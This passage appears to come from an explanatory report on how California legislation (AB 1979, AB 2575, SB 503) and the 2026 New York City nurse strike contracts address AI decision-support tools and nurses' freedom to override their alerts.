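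Hospitals may have accepted AB 1979 partly because it leaves them this freedom. KALW reported that hospital groups opposed it, while California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association as neutral after amendments. AB 2575 would have added the protection against retaliation that AB 1979 lacks and let workers complain to the Labor Commissioner. Newsom vetoed it, but Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) says he praised its goals and urged lawmakers to try again. He also signed SB 503, which requires developers and users of decision support to reduce and document bias. That could affect a threshold that works badly for one group of patients, but the law doesn't protect a nurse who ignores the threshold.

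Nurses in New York City sought protection through their contracts instead. They went on strike at NewYork-Presbyterian, Mount Sinai and Montefiore on 12 January 2026. About 10,500 nurses at Mount Sinai and Montefiore ratified three-year contracts on 11 February, which the union said included AI protections, according to Fortune (2026). About 4,200 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian approved theirs on 21 February, after 41 days on strike. Good Morning America (2026) reports that this contract also included AI safeguards for the first time.

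The New York State Nurses Association lists the safeguards among the strike's gains, alongside staffing standards and pay rises of more than 12%. The safeguards could mean protection against replacement, advance notice of new tools or a right to reject an alert. The exact wording matters because an arbitrator enforces the contract as written. Beebe found at UC Davis that a right to discuss a device before its launch did not give nurses a veto over it. Similarly, a clause that protected jobs could leave a nurse with no defence for rejecting an alert.
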